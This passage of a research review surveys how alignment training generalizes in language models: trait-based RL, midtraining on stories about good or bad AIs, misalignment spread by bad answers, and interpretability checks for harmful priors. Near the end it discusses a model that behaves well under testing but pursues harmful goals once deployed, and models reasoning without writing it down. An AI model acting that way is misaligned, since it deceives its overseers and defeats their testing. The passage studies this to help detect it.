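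Jagadeesh and colleagues also reused the conversations from the 15-trait experiment but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. Scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits had significantly improved scores on seven. The gains therefore came from rewarding the traits, not from the subjects of the conversations.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with publicly available models and their own data. They reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker ones with other models. They suspect that their data were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

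### When training changes little outside its subject

Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve behavior in broader audits.

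In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tried to shape a model's prior before reinforcement learning began. Researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of o4-mini, on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that behaved badly, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then received the same further training in math, coding and reasoning.

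On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about badly behaved ones usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. On one chat test, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read about good ones. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

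Each set of documents contained about 340 million tokens, or roughly a billion bits by Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token. Yet the documents had much less effect on distant behavior than 6,000 bad answers had on GPT-4o, perhaps partly because the documents described other AIs, while the bad answers were examples of what the model itself should write. The later reinforcement learning also changed behavior more than the documents did. OpenAI cautions that other kinds of documents, or training on them earlier, might work better.

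Bad examples may also spread more easily because they are more surprising. Suppose a careful assistant gives bad advice 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. One piece of bad advice multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50, while one piece of good advice multiplies the odds that it is careful by only about two. If this is right, good examples are most informative where the model often behaves badly. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose hard cases, on which ordinary training scored only 0.41 out of 1, and this may have helped their results spread.

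Different kinds of good behavior are also only weakly related. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.11, so a model's score on one test is a poor predictor of its score on another.

### Telling a helpful prior from a harmful one

A model's prior determines whether it does what people would have wanted on prompts nobody judged. A helpful prior and a harmful one can both fit all the existing judgments, so developers need other evidence to tell them apart.

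A judgment is most informative on a prompt where a model with a harmful prior is likely to fail. If such a model would fail on 20% of some set of prompts, 14 judgments on that set that find no failures are enough to rule it out with 95% confidence. To find such prompts, developers can look for disagreements among several copies of a model, as Christiano and colleagues did with their three reward models. But copies with the same prior can all agree on a wrong answer. Even the best of the 100 BERT copies got a third of the swapped sentences wrong.

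Developers can also look inside the model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the activity of the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. However, the researchers already knew what kind of misbehavior to look for, and the training had been short. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognize it as a problem.

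The BERT copies also differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that handled word order well lie in a different basin from those that ignored it. Basins are regions of low error separated by higher error. Comparing weights could sort the copies into two groups, and a few targeted judgments would then show which group was better.

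A further test is to push the model toward bad behavior. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instructed models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score on five health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14 for the ordinary model, but only from 0.46 to 0.34 for the model trained on good traits. They also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the trait-trained model then lost 0.08 points, while a model that had not been through reinforcement learning lost 0.36. This comparison didn't include a model with ordinary reinforcement learning alone, so that training might explain some of the resistance.

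Researchers are also trying to predict which traits training will strengthen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If these measurements become reliable, developers could correct a harmful tendency while the model is still in training.

The hardest case is a model that behaves well during training and testing but pursues harmful goals once people start using it. UK AISI calls this the worst outcome inductive biases could produce. If the model could always recognize a test, no number of judgments on test outputs would reveal the problem, and developers would have to rely on evidence from inside the model or from its training. Reading the model's written reasoning may not be enough either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models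 at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.
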